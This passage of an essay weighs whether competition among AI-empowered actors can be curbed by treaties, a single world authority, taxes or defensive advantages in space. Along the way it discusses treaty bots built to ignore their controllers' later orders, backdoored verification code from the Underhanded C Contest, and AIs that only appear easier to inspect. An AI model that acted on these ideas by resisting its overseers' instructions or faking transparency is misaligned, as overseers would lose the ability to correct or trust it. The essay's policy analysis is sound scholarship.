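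By this standard, knowledge is fairly safe, since nobody can build a starship while being badly wrong about physics. But a power-maximiser would have little reason to study the history of music, and it might even benefit from not knowing certain things. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith imagines a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes a mind more powerful. Strong enough selection would produce minds that were wrong about that branch but brilliant at everything else. He makes a similar point about ethics. Suppose there are objective moral truths, and every superintelligence discovers them and feels some desire to act on them. Competition would still favour minds in which this desire was weaker, so the winners might know what was good without acting on it.

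Consciousness matters more than any other item on the list, because without it there may be nobody for whom anything is good or bad. Carlsmith considers it an open question whether a highly capable mind could lack it. Perhaps any mind that understands itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, in which case the winners almost certainly would be. AIs also have to solve many of the problems that human brains evolved to solve, but they may solve them differently, without consciousness. Carlsmith compares building such AIs to building a machine with wings and other features of a bird without understanding how birds fly, in which case the machine probably wouldn't fly.

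One of Carlsmith's thought experiments gives some reason to think that machines can be conscious. Suppose you discovered that your brain was a computer made of gold, and aliens built another out of silver that ran exactly the same program. The silver brain would behave just as yours does, and no step in the program checks what the computer is made of. It is hard to believe that only the gold one would be conscious. He warns that real brains may not work enough like computers for the argument to carry over. Even if it does, it covers only a change of material, and competition would change the program, as it does in Bostrom's story about outsourcing.

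There may also be no further fact about whether a very alien mind is conscious. Carlsmith takes seriously the view that the physical facts about a mind are all the facts there are. Asking whether such a mind is conscious might then be like asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The air vibrates, nobody has an experience of hearing, and there is nothing else to find out. But someone who cared deeply about sounds would still have to decide whether they cared about the vibrations or the experience. If consciousness is like this, the value of v depends partly on what we decide to care about.

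Carlsmith is more doubtful that pleasure would survive. It may come with getting what one wants, which the winners would often do, but a mind could presumably register success without enjoying it. Pain can motivate as well as pleasure can, and varying degrees of either alone could let a worker tell better results from worse ones. Efficiency alone therefore gives little reason to expect happy workers or miserable ones.

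This could be good news for anyone who cares about AI workers even slightly. Time off reduces output, but a worker that enjoys its job may cost no more than one that hates it. If so, an owner could make her workers happy without falling behind competitors. She would have to know how to make workers that actually enjoy their jobs, though, rather than ones that only report enjoying them.

Some people hope that beauty comes with efficiency, as it seems to in a gazelle. Carlsmith replies that missiles are efficient and not especially beautiful. The winners' world might at least be varied. A universe full of paperclips seems bleak partly because it is monotonous, whereas a continuing contest between changing strategies might look more like a rainforest. Carlsmith finds little comfort in intricate machinery by itself, and without consciousness nobody would be there to admire it.

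Overall, Carlsmith thinks a world of power-maximisers might be all right, though it would still have wars. He suggests that people might feel about it roughly as they do about nature, which some admire and others find appalling. He also thinks nobody should simply let unrestrained competition happen, because it could plausibly be terrible. This caution seems justified even if v is probably high, because the change might be impossible to reverse.

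A low opinion of the winners' world could partly reflect a lack of imagination. Carlsmith doesn't want to preserve human values exactly as they are, since he thinks people still have much to learn about what is good. A listener suggested that the winners might have good things of their own that no human has thought of. Carlsmith replied that any specific thing is unlikely to arise by accident. That is a sensible starting point, but anyone who had applied it to the first bacteria would have wrongly concluded that their descendants would never make music.

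### Does it matter that competition made us?

Bostrom argues that competition may have turned bacteria into beings that write symphonies only by luck, so we cannot assume that more competition would produce something better still. He calls that assumption Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone evolves who can think about the question. The inhabitants of the other planets would all look back on a long history of progress, as we do. We therefore cannot tell from our own history, at least without much closer study, whether such progress is normal.

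Even if progress so far was almost inevitable, it might not continue. Carlsmith illustrates this with three fish. A small fish produces a middle-sized fish, which eats it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that this happened and still have an excellent reason not to produce a big fish.

A member of Carlsmith's audience offered markets as a more encouraging example, since firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets serve customers in proportion to their wealth. If two unconscious machines owned everything, and one wanted staples and the other paperclips, the market would serve them perfectly. Someone who thinks that satisfying preferences is good no matter who has them could approve of this world, but anyone who thinks value requires consciousness would consider it worthless.

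The inference from our own history is least reassuring about care for the weak. In the trading example, honesty was the better strategy because a cheated trader could stop cooperating. If the victim is too weak to resist or leave, the cheat gains 5 in every round instead of once, and honesty is never the better strategy. Merging with stronger minds would not help the weak much either. Another commenter on Millidge's talk expects minds that merge to combine their goals in proportion to their bargaining power, so an AI with 1% of the power would get 1% of the say and a creature with no power would get none.

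Chickens are already in this position, since they cannot make contracts or explain what they want, and people decide on their behalf. Carlsmith points out that most people who eat meat would not deny that animals feel pain, and would not kick a chicken for fun. Factory farms exist anyway. Humans are the kind of creature that Millidge's argument describes, and show each other a great deal of love and fairness, but they still treat powerless animals very badly when it is convenient.

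Yet people also nurse dying relatives, rescue injured birds and send money to strangers they will never meet, so competition evidently hasn't eliminated kindness to the powerless. One commenter suggests this is because people tend to follow cooperative rules even when they would gain by breaking them. This makes them easy to exploit, but it works well enough while everyone else is equally exploitable. If that is right, such kindness depends on minds that follow rough rules instead of calculating, and advanced AIs might not need them.

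A calculating agent might still protect the weak if it feared becoming weak itself. Millidge mentions the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed judging a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if we did not know our own place in that society. Where fortunes rise and fall unpredictably, powerful agents have a selfish reason to accept rules chosen this way. But that reason extends only to those whose position they might someday share, which excludes animals such as chickens.

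Aligned AI offers a way around this problem, because people who already care about the weak can tell their AIs to protect them. Their kindness would still have to survive competition, but it would not have to evolve again. If Shulman is right that good values need not slow their holders down much, kindness could survive for a very long time, even in a universe where it would never have evolved.

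## Could rivals agree to stop, or must one authority make them?

States often fail to reach deals that would leave all of them better off, and war is the most destructive example. So rivals might not agree to stop competing, even if almost nobody wants the world that competition would produce.

### Why rivals fight over what they could share

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so both would do better to agree on the final division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

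Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Alternatively, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, let p be A's chance of winning, and let a and b be what war would cost A and B, as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share lies between

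p − a and p + b.

There is always a deal that both sides prefer to war if both would lose something by fighting, the prize can be divided, and neither side likes gambling or enjoys fighting for its own sake.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If both people in the example are certain of winning, each demands at least $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them. Talking may not help, because a weak side would also claim to be strong.

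Something like this happened before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, largely because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's leaders had better intelligence about Russian forces, and they knew how much their own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan.

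The other reason is that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could give it 60% of the disputed resources and avoid the fighting. But those resources would make the first country stronger, and it cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. The second country may prefer to fight while it still has a 40% chance of winning.

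Unequal growth can cause the same problem even if no territory changes hands. Suppose a seabed will yield 100 this decade and 1,000 over all later decades, and a war would cost each side 100. The music-loving country would have an 80% chance of winning a war today, but its faster-growing neighbour will have an 80% chance from next decade on. For the music-lovers, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 1,100 − 100 = 780. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this decade, which is the whole yield. After that, the neighbour has to offer them only what they could expect from a later war, which is 0.2 × 1,000 − 100 = 100. Waiting is worth at most 200 in total. The neighbour can expect only 120 from a war now, so both countries would prefer a deal that gave the music-lovers 800 and the neighbour 300. But the neighbour cannot make a binding promise to share the later yield.

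So actors who expect others to outgrow them have a reason to attack while they are still strong, even if they are otherwise peaceful. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to artificial superintelligence. It concludes that both problems, especially the inability to make binding promises, create a significant risk that states will attack before a rival develops superintelligence. The concern seems reasonable, because the larger and more sudden the shift in power, the less a rising state can offer in advance to make up for it.

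A large advantage from striking first can also rule out a stable deal. If a surprise attack gave either person in the $100 example a 75% chance of winning, attacking would be worth $55, and no split could give both that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each shoot the other in the back if they could. Expecting to meet again doesn't restrain them, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. Fearon thinks advantages this large are rare and that smaller ones mainly reduce the number of workable deals.

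Even successful deterrence can be expensive. The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list "costs of peace" among the reasons rational actors fight. If two states must each spend a tenth of their income on weapons forever to deter each other, one decisive war may look cheaper. If they keep the peace, the weapons still use up money that could have paid for things like orchestras.

### Could AI make promises credible?

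People sometimes enforce agreements without any higher authority. Assadi describes the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s agreed to limit the number of fishing licences. They divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them, and moved along one place each day so that everyone got a turn at the best spots. They monitored the agreement themselves, presumably with ease, since anyone whose place was taken would notice. States have also cooperated to phase out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But industry could replace those chemicals at a tolerable cost, while an actor that competes by growing has no substitute for growth.

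AI might help rivals understand what they are bargaining about. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had realised they were starting a total war. AI advisers could predict consequences better and handle more complicated negotiations, and anger wouldn't affect their advice.

Cryptography might help rivals prove claims to each other without exposing secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might use a similar method to show that enough of its missiles would survive an attack, without revealing where they are. AI developers faced a smaller version of this problem in 2026, when they wanted outside evaluators to vouch for them but feared exposing trade secrets. However, a proof about a list of missiles doesn't establish that the missiles exist.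 Someone still has to check the list against the actual missiles, using sensors or inspections that both sides trust.

Countries can make their promises more credible by putting money at stake. Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining a climate treaty deposit large sums in escrow and lose them if they break the treaty. Assadi thinks this could work for peace treaties too. The deposit would have to exceed whatever a country could gain by cheating, and it would have to grow with the country's wealth. If a country deposits a tenth of its wealth and then becomes a thousand times richer, the original deposit is only a ten-thousandth of its wealth. Whoever holds the money must also be able to refuse to return it, even to the strongest signatory. Cryptographic escrow services, which now mostly serve criminals, for example to collect ransoms for stolen data, can do this without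 a bank. However, they can hold only digital money, not physical assets such as a fleet or a province.

Rivals might instead build what Bostrom and Shulman call a "treaty bot", a machine that enforces the treaty. An AI that always obeys its controller is unsuitable for this job, because it will break the treaty when its controller tells it to. For the same reason, inspecting an AI's instructions gives a rival little assurance if the AI's controller can change them later. A treaty bot has to ignore later orders from everyone who built it, and each builder must be sure that the others have not hidden a way to regain control.

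The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, shows how hard that could be. Entrants write software that looks harmless to expert readers but secretly misbehaves. In 2015, the organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that tries to reduce nuclear dangers, on a simulated disarmament treaty. Inspectors would measure an object that one state presented as a warhead, and software would compare the measurement with one from a trusted reference object. To protect weapon secrets, the software would report only whether the two matched.

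The entrants had to write a version that worked properly in tests but later accepted objects that didn't match. Such a version would let a state get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping real ones. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analysed, so an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a warhead.

The contest shows that such deception is possible, but not how often it would succeed. Real inspectors would have more time and much more at stake. According to Assadi, the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that the trick might have failed in a language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. But the builders could still misunderstand what they had proved. AI could search for hidden flaws far more thoroughly than any human, but it could also help design them. Its effect therefore depends on whether hiding a flaw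 is easier than finding one.

Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly, because they could show one another their code and alter themselves to make their promises binding. Assadi is not convinced, because today's AI systems consist largely of numbers produced by training, and future systems of the same kind might understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. Competition might reward systems that redesigned themselves to be easier to understand, since others could trust them more. But it could also reward systems that only appeared easier to understand, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

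### What would a power-maximiser agree to?

Even perfect promises help only if both parties want to make them. Power-maximisers don't want the competition to end, so Carlsmith doubts that agreement can stop them. He imagines them refusing to limit weapons because they love weapons.

This argument seems right about growth but too pessimistic about war. Every actor has something to gain from avoiding war unless it enjoys fighting for its own sake. A power-maximiser that wants resources would rather divide a star system than lose half of it in a battle. It might therefore accept borders, limits on weapons, or a rule against sending two fleets to the same star.

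However, such treaties would not stop selection. Suppose a power-maximiser and a garden-lover each spend a fifth of their income on weapons. The power-maximiser reinvests the remaining 80%, while the garden-lover spends 10% on gardens and reinvests 70%. If they agree to disarm completely, they can reinvest 100% and 90%. Both grow faster, but their reinvestment rates still differ by 10 percentage points. If the rate of return is the same for both and doesn't change, the garden-lover's relative wealth falls just as quickly as before the treaty.

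To stop this, power-maximisers would have to give up some growth. They would never do that for the sake of the gardens, but they might under threat. If they owned 1% of the world's wealth and would certainly lose a war, they would gain by accepting a permanent limit of 2%. But they would have every reason to break the agreement as soon as they could get away with it, so the others would have to keep watching them, stay strong enough to punish them, and agree on who would pay for this.

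A garden-lover needs similar protection if she gives up distant stars in return for a guarantee that she can keep her own. Her best chance is to get an enforceable guarantee while the power-maximiser still needs something from her. Trade with power-maximisers is therefore possible, but a deal that permanently limits their growth needs an enforcer they can never overpower.

### Why one region's rules may not be enough

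Bostrom argues that the enforcer must have authority over everyone. Since some people already want to maximise their power, he proposes changing the conditions that make seeking growth advantageous. Laws and institutions already help determine which ways of life succeed, so he doesn't regard this as propping up the weak.

He prefers taxes and subsidies to outright bans. For example, banning the Mindless Outsourcers from renting mental skills would give up everything that renting could produce. With a tax, people would still rent skills for the tasks where renting helped most, and the revenue could support minds that kept more of their own abilities. Agents that care only about growth could still exist and do useful work. The tax would only need to be high enough to keep the way of life it protects thriving.

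The earlier model of growth gives an idea of how high that is. Suppose garden-lovers own a share s of all wealth and spend a fraction c of their income on gardens. Power-maximisers pay a tax on their income, and the garden-lovers receive and reinvest the proceeds. The two groups grow equally fast if the tax rate is

c × s.

If garden-lovers own half of all wealth and spend a tenth of their income on gardens, the tax rate is 5%. If they own a tenth of all wealth, it is 1%. The tax is low because it only has to make up for what they spend on gardens, not for everything they own.

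People who like gardens might not pay for this protection voluntarily. Suppose a million people would each give up to $100 to ensure that there are still garden-lovers in the distant future, and that a $10 million fund could ensure this. If each of them paid $10, they would all get what they wanted. But one person's $10 is only a millionth of the fund, so each is tempted to leave it to the others. Bostrom gives this free-rider problem as a reason not to rely on the market.

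A single region could impose the tax, but he argues that selection would then resume between regions. Suppose two regions start with equal wealth, garden-lovers own half of each, and only one region has the 5% tax. In the taxed region, both groups reinvest 95% of their income and stay equally rich. In the untaxed region, power-maximisers gradually acquire nearly everything, so the region reinvests more and grows faster. The table shows the result after an untaxed power-maximiser's wealth has grown by a factor G.

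| G | Taxing region's wealth ÷ other region's | Garden-lovers' wealth in taxing region ÷ in other region |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 94% | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 80% | 2 |
| 10^35 | 4% | 56 |

The table supports Bostrom's reasoning, since the taxing region eventually falls far behind. But this happens only after an enormous amount of growth, and until then the garden-lovers are better off with the tax than without it. So a regional tax can be worth having even if the region's share of the world's wealth shrinks. The tax fails completely if the richer neighbour attacks, so strong defences might be an alternative to a world authority.

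The model also assumes that nobody moves. Power-maximisers could take their wealth to the untaxed region, leaving the garden-lovers with no one to tax. The taxed region could forbid them to leave with their property, but enforcing that would require harsher controls than collecting a low tax. A worldwide tax would avoid this problem because power-maximisers would have no untaxed region to move to.

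Any such tax also requires someone to decide who counts as a garden-lover. If the government subsidised people who said they loved gardens, power-maximisers would say so too. Subsidising actual gardens might work better, but some owners would then plant the cheapest thing that qualified.

### What counts as a single authority?

Bostrom suggests that power-maximisers would not necessarily win in a world without such controls. In a war over resources, garden-lovers and power-maximisers might join the same alliances and bargain for the support of groups that had not yet chosen a side. If advanced minds could inspect one another and commit themselves permanently, some garden-lovers might join the winning alliance on good terms. Their allies could not betray them afterwards, even if they were no longer useful.

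This is a real alternative to extinction, but garden-lovers who chose the losing side would get nothing, and a war on that scale might kill everyone. The scenario is also slightly odd, because minds that could bind themselves permanently could overcome one of Fearon's two obstacles to peace and would have less reason to fight. They might still disagree about who would win. Bostrom himself regards the war as a destructive detour, because the victorious alliance would be a singleton, which people could try to create directly.

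Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution is less radical than it sounds, because he counts such an alliance as a singleton. His definition is broad enough to include a stable treaty among independent countries and the self-enforcing moral code mentioned earlier. Even a world in which every advanced culture came to hold the same values could be one.

Assadi admits that the boundary between a world government and strong coordination without one is fuzzy. His example is the United States under the Articles of Confederation in the 1780s, when it was unclear whether the country was one state or many.

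A moral code could stop selection only if breaking it slowed an actor's growth at least as much as following it did. Suppose followers spend a tenth of their income on gardens, and trading mainly with one another raises their return from 4.5% to 5% a year. A follower's wealth then grows at 4.5%, as fast as that of a power-maximiser who earns 4.5% outside the group and reinvests everything. If followers were a large majority, even a selfish actor might join. But outsiders could trade with one another too, and if there were enough of them, the penalty for leaving would shrink and more followers would leave. Such a code could be stable when nearly everyone followed it but collapse after a large enough shock.

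Agreement about values would remove the cause of the problem. Assadi suggests three ways it could come about. Many political disputes may be about facts rather than values, and better research could settle them. There may also be moral truths that everyone will eventually discover, as they discover truths of physics. Or people who reflect carefully on their values may end up with similar ones, even if there are no such truths. But some people may be unwilling to reflect, and a power-maximiser could know what was right without caring. Near-agreement would help the majority write and enforce a treaty, but the treaty would still have to deal with the exceptions.

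A singleton would also have to prevent selection within itself. Its ministries, companies and provinces could still compete, and those that cared most about growing might gain control of the whole. Carlsmith points out that selection can operate at many levels at once. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs well enough that no faction could overturn its constitution.

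Enforcing laws across interstellar distances would be harder still. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give every settler a fundamental desire to obey a few basic laws, including a law that their descendants must share that desire. It could postpone wide settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. Reliable alignment would make the plan more plausible, at least for machine settlers, but the laws would have to be right before the settlers left.

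### What central control could cost

The most obvious danger is that the single authority could be a tyranny. Bostrom notes that when one state becomes oppressive or adopts a ruinous economic system today, other states can limit the damage by overtaking it, intervening, taking in its refugees, or showing its people that life could be better. A bad single authority would face none of these pressures, and surveillance and control over people's minds might let it last forever.

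Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks the rulers of a worldwide totalitarian state would have reason to let it stagnate. Rulers who face rivals must allow some new ideas or fall behind. Without rivals, they could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes might threaten them.

Even a well-meaning authority could settle on a false theory of what is good and then prevent the experiments that would have exposed the error. Carlsmith worries about a world that stops growing and learning, and he compares central controllers to guilds and monopolies that keep newcomers out because newcomers would do better. He also says that people who support central control tend to imagine their favourite version of it, which may not be the version they get.

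Without competition, an authority may also decay. Hanson observes that organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to "rot" as they age, and he suspects that a world government would too. If it collapsed, people would have accepted the downsides of central control without permanently stopping selection. Assadi points out that even a million-year government would last for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

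An authority would also harm the new minds it refused to allow. Carlsmith says that stopping power-maximisers might mean banning the creation of minds with such values, or limiting reproduction, technology, military power and space settlement. He compares this to Cronus in Greek myth, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. An authority would have to judge which minds were dangerous before they had done anything wrong, and might prevent the existence of beings whose lives were as valuable as ours. Bostrom's tax is much gentler, because it would let power-maximisers live and only stop them from crowding out everyone else.

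A singleton could limit some of these dangers. Bostrom thinks it could contain many different societies, much as a liberal democracy contains people with different aims, and do little more than guarantee security. He thinks it could allow experiments and intervene only if they threatened its constitution. But an authority strong enough to stop every rival would also be strong enough to exceed its original purpose. A constitution would protect people only if the authority could not change it, but then the authority could not correct mistakes in it.

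The world may need some central control for other reasons. Carlsmith mentions technologies that could let anyone destroy everything, and actors who would create suffering for its own sake. If people had to set up an authority to deal with those threats, also giving it power to restrain competition might add less danger than creating an authority for that purpose alone.

Whether the price is worth paying depends partly on how bad the alternative is. Let the value of the best future be 1, the value of uncontrolled competition u, and the value of a bad singleton b. If a singleton would turn out either ideal or bad, then creating one is better on average only if the chance of a good one is above

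(u − b) ÷ (1 − b).

If competition would preserve 30% of the possible value and a bad singleton would be worth nothing, the chance of getting a good singleton must exceed 30% to justify creating one. If a bad singleton would be as terrible as the best future is good (b = −1), the chance must exceed 65%. If competition would preserve 80%, the two thresholds are 80% and 90%. Nobody knows the real values, but anyone who thinks the power-maximisers' world might be fairly good should be much more confident in an authority before creating it.

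Attempts to create an authority can be dangerous too, especially if one state tries to impose it by force. Other states might attack first to prevent this, for the same reasons they feel threatened by a rising power. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to pursue agreements among many parties than a world government. This seems a sensible place to start, because a limited treaty can reduce waste and war even if it doesn't stop selection, and its members can leave if it goes wrong. But power-maximisers could leave too, and a treaty strong enough to stop them would have most of the dangers of a singleton. Carlsmith acknowledges these dangers but still thinks that the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition, at least where power-maximisers are concerned.

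## Could strong defence make it safe to stop competing?

Unlike treaties and world authorities, strong defences might not depend on what other people are willing to do. If holding land costs far less than seizing it, the music-loving country can stop investing, spend its whole income on concerts and still keep everything it owns, however rich its neighbour becomes. Assadi treats a strong defence advantage as a separate escape from competition because it requires no agreement.

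His tentative example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples gradually took the good land on the continents from foragers, but before the early modern period their ships could not reach the remotest islands, so the Andamanese could go on foraging. A few of them still do. The sea protected them only until navigation improved. An Indian law that forbids outsiders to approach now partly protects the people of North Sentinel, one of the islands.

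North Korea is a less peaceful example of a weak country that is hard to conquer. Assadi puts its economy at about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has far more than a twentieth of the political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Deterrence like this depends on the threat to hit back, so new defences could undermine it. Assadi thinks a nuclear power might be able to conquer the world if it alone learned to block missiles.

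### How strong would defence have to be?

Suppose an attacker has to spend k times as much as the owner has spent on defence, and the owner has put a fraction x of her wealth into defence. Robbing her costs more than she owns if

k × x > 1.

If attack costs a hundred times as much as defence, a defender can make attacking her unprofitable by spending just over 1% of her wealth. This holds even if the attacker is a million times richer, because the attack would still cost more than the attacker could take from her.

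But some attackers don't care about profit. They might want to eliminate a future rival or punish a heresy. To stop them, a defender has to make an attack cost more than they can afford. In the earlier arithmetic, an actor that spent a tenth of its income on non-competitive values ended up with about 1/3,000 of a power-maximiser's wealth after growth on a cosmic scale. If that actor put a tenth of its wealth into defence, an attack would have to cost about 30,000 times as much as the defence before the power-maximiser couldn't afford it. That ratio keeps rising for as long as the power-maximiser's wealth grows faster than the defender's.

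### Keeping a star and winning more of them

Defence protects what an actor already holds but doesn't secure a share of what nobody owns yet. The Andamanese, for example, kept their islands but got none of the continents. Suppose a garden-lover and a power-maximiser each own one star, and 98 others are unclaimed. If the garden-lover stops expanding and the power-maximiser takes the rest, she has 1% of the stars instead of the 50% she would have had from an even split. Bostrom worries about lost opportunities like those 49 stars.

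She could instead put off her gardens until every star has an owner, as Shulman's Eudaimonians would. That plan needs strong defences, because otherwise it might never be safe to stop competing, and she would have to postpone the gardens forever. It also needs patience, because without it she would be secure, but only on a single star. Assadi is unsure whether people will give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future.

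Stopping early could also weaken the defences. The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* points out that the institutions most likely to control defensive AI, such as armies, police forces and companies, may have no mandate or wish to settle space. A rival that did settle it could then become too strong for them. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a rival that collected 1% of the Sun's light would have about 20 million times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* notes that a weaker country might even overtake the leading one by building solar collectors in space while the leader was still building up its economy on the ground.

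One commenter on the post expects Earth to have the advantage at first, because a cheap projectile might wreck a huge, expensive structure in space. This seems plausible, but it depends on attack being cheap. Earth would also have to fire while the structure was still small, when its owner might have done nothing hostile. So an actor that wants to be left alone may still have to expand for a while, or threaten others who expand.

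### How secure owners could still lose

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that free markets would protect what we value: theft, changes in values and free-riding. A defence advantage helps mainly with theft, and only with some kinds of it. The case for relying on markets is that future owners might find their own balance between enjoyment and investment, just as people today see no special need to tax investment so that others will enjoy themselves more.

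Robbery could be a coup or a long series of small raids. Garden-lovers could rob power-maximisers too, but Bostrom expects the more productive side to come out ahead. He also counts unfair laws as a kind of theft, and weapons that keep out foreign armies don't prevent such laws. If power-maximisers inside the music-loving country grow richer every year, they can hire more and more lobbyists, and parliament may eventually tax concerts and subsidise factories.

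Strong defences don't stop owners from changing their minds either. Even a slow drift adds up if no converts replace the people who leave. Suppose that nobody steals anything, but in each century one garden estate in a thousand passes to an heir who cares only about growth, and none ever passes back. Half the gardens are gone after about 69,000 years, and only about one in 22,000 is left after a million years.

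Free-riding can weaken both defence and any fund for preserving gardens. If a single shield protects a thousand owners living around one star, each would like the others to pay for it. They may need a local government that can tax them, but the strongest owners could then try to control it.

### Would distance protect a star?

The best argument that defence is strong rests on the size of space. In the essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge asks how worried rival civilisations should be about one another once they have settled the universe. He warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about details. If the defender usually wins, whoever settles a galaxy first may keep it. Rob Wiblin, who devoted a 2026 podcast episode to the analysis, thinks the answer might even affect decisions humanity faces fairly soon.

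An invasion fleet has to stop when it arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the essay's point that invaders cannot count on finding equipment to slow them down, so they must carry their own braking fuel. By the earlier formula, landing one kilogram after a trip at 99% of the speed of light uses up 100 kilograms. Hitting the target at that speed with a kilogram that never brakes uses only about seven. But a missile can only destroy things, so an attacker that wants the star's resources has to use the larger amount.

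Distance also gives the defender time to prepare. If she sees the launch from d light-years away, and c is the speed of light, then an attack at speed v reaches her

d × (c/v − 1) years

after she sees it. The table compares a launch from ten light-years away with one from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is about 2.5 million light-years away.

| Speed of attack | Warning from 10 light-years | Warning from Andromeda |
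|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 13 months | 280,000 years |
| 0.99c | 37 days | 25,000 years |
| 0.999c | 3.7 days | 2,500 years |
| 0.9999c | 9 hours | 250 years |

A defender who misses the launch gets far less time. An anonymous online critique of Millidge's essay, *SPACE-WARFARE-ANALYSIS*, considers a missile that travels at 0.9c towards a target 100 kilometres wide. The missile takes about 4,000 seconds to cover the last light-hour. Pushing it sideways at 25 metres per second at the start of that stretch would shift its path by 100 kilometres, enough to make it miss. But the defender sees the missile at that point only 400 seconds before it arrives. To get 4,000 seconds of warning, the defender must detect light that left the missile when it was about ten light-hours away, nearly twice as far out as Pluto.

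Targets can move, too. An attacker ten light-years away sees a space habitat as it was ten years ago, and a missile at 0.9c needs another eleven years to get there. If the habitat changed its speed by one metre per second just after the light left, it would be about 660,000 kilometres from its expected position by the time the missile arrived, or fifty times the width of the Earth. A missile that can track the habitat and steer cancels much of this advantage, although the habitat can keep dodging.

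According to the critique, Millidge is probably right that defence wins, but several steps in his argument are wrong. For example, lasers spread across a galaxy could not act as one giant weapon during a battle, because no signal could coordinate them quickly enough. The critique is an unsigned web page, so it is weak support for the conclusion, but its arithmetic is easy to check.

A defender might also make conquest pointless, which is one reason Sandberg treats claimed systems as safe. A civilisation able to turn matter into energy could burn everything it owned before the invaders got it, so they would have used vast resources to capture nothing. He notes that this would not deter anyone who wanted something other than resources.

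The threat is also harder to make believable for someone who loves what she would have to burn. If an invader offers to spare a tenth of her gardens in return for surrender, she would rather accept than burn them all, and the invader knows it. She could make the threat believable by ordering an obedient AI to burn everything if she is invaded, whatever the invader offers, and to ignore any later order to stop. But then a false alarm could destroy the gardens.

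The expansion of the universe should eventually give groups of galaxies perfect protection from one another, by carrying them apart so fast that nothing can cross between them. Assadi, citing a 2021 paper by the philosopher Toby Ord, says this will take tens of billions of years, while Sandberg's figure is about a hundred billion. Some small stars should shine for trillions of years, so a patient group could have a long and safe future after the separation. However, expansion offers no protection within a group of galaxies, because gravity holds the group together. Neighbours in the Milky Way and Andromeda, for example, could go on fighting.

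### Reasons to expect successful attacks

Carlsmith says people often tell him confidently that space warfare favours defence, and their confidence surprises him. He is right to be wary, because these arguments apply today's physics to the weapons of civilisations that may be millions of years older than ours, and a single unexpected weapon could reverse the conclusion.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk, who otherwise expects defence to win, suggests that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets because they can't change course quickly enough to dodge an attack. A thin solar collector wider than a planet is one example. Owners could build smaller, tougher collectors, but they would get less energy from them. Safety would then take far more resources than the weapons themselves, and a cautious owner would grow more slowly than a reckless one.

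Gwern disagrees with Millidge in *Colder Wars*, arguing that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain. He compares this reasoning to that of early Cold War strategists who wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. The United States didn't attack, and both countries survived, but Gwern doubts that this is reassuring. A strike is most tempting when it can destroy a rival completely, and a civilisation on one planet is much easier to destroy than one with a million scattered habitats. Gwern could therefore be right about the first few centuries of settlement even if Millidge is right about later periods.

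Military writers disagree about whether defence has the advantage even in space near Earth. The Space Review uses the theory of Carl von Clausewitz, a nineteenth-century Prussian strategist, to argue that defence is stronger than attack there and that the United States has wrongly built its space strategy on the opposite assumption. Other strategists think the side that seizes the initiative has the advantage. We can't infer much about war between stars from either view, because an attacker can reach satellites near Earth in minutes but would take years to reach another star.

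The commenter who worries about soft targets puts the chance that defence dominates in most respects at about 80%. If it does, whoever reaches a star first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker was willing to use far more. The commenter infers that letting power-maximisers compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. When asked for reasons, the commenter gave a short argument based on distance and cost, so the 80% is a considered guess.

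To get from 80% to 20%, one has to assume that power-maximisers destroy everything if attack is easy and nothing if defence is. Both assumptions are doubtful. If power-maximisers also won enough unclaimed stars to cost 30% of the value in worlds where defence dominates, the average loss would be

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%.

If their worlds contained some good things, the loss would be smaller. The commenter and Carlsmith also disagree less than these numbers suggest, because the commenter thinks serious precautions would be needed if defence did not dominate or while nobody knew whether it did.

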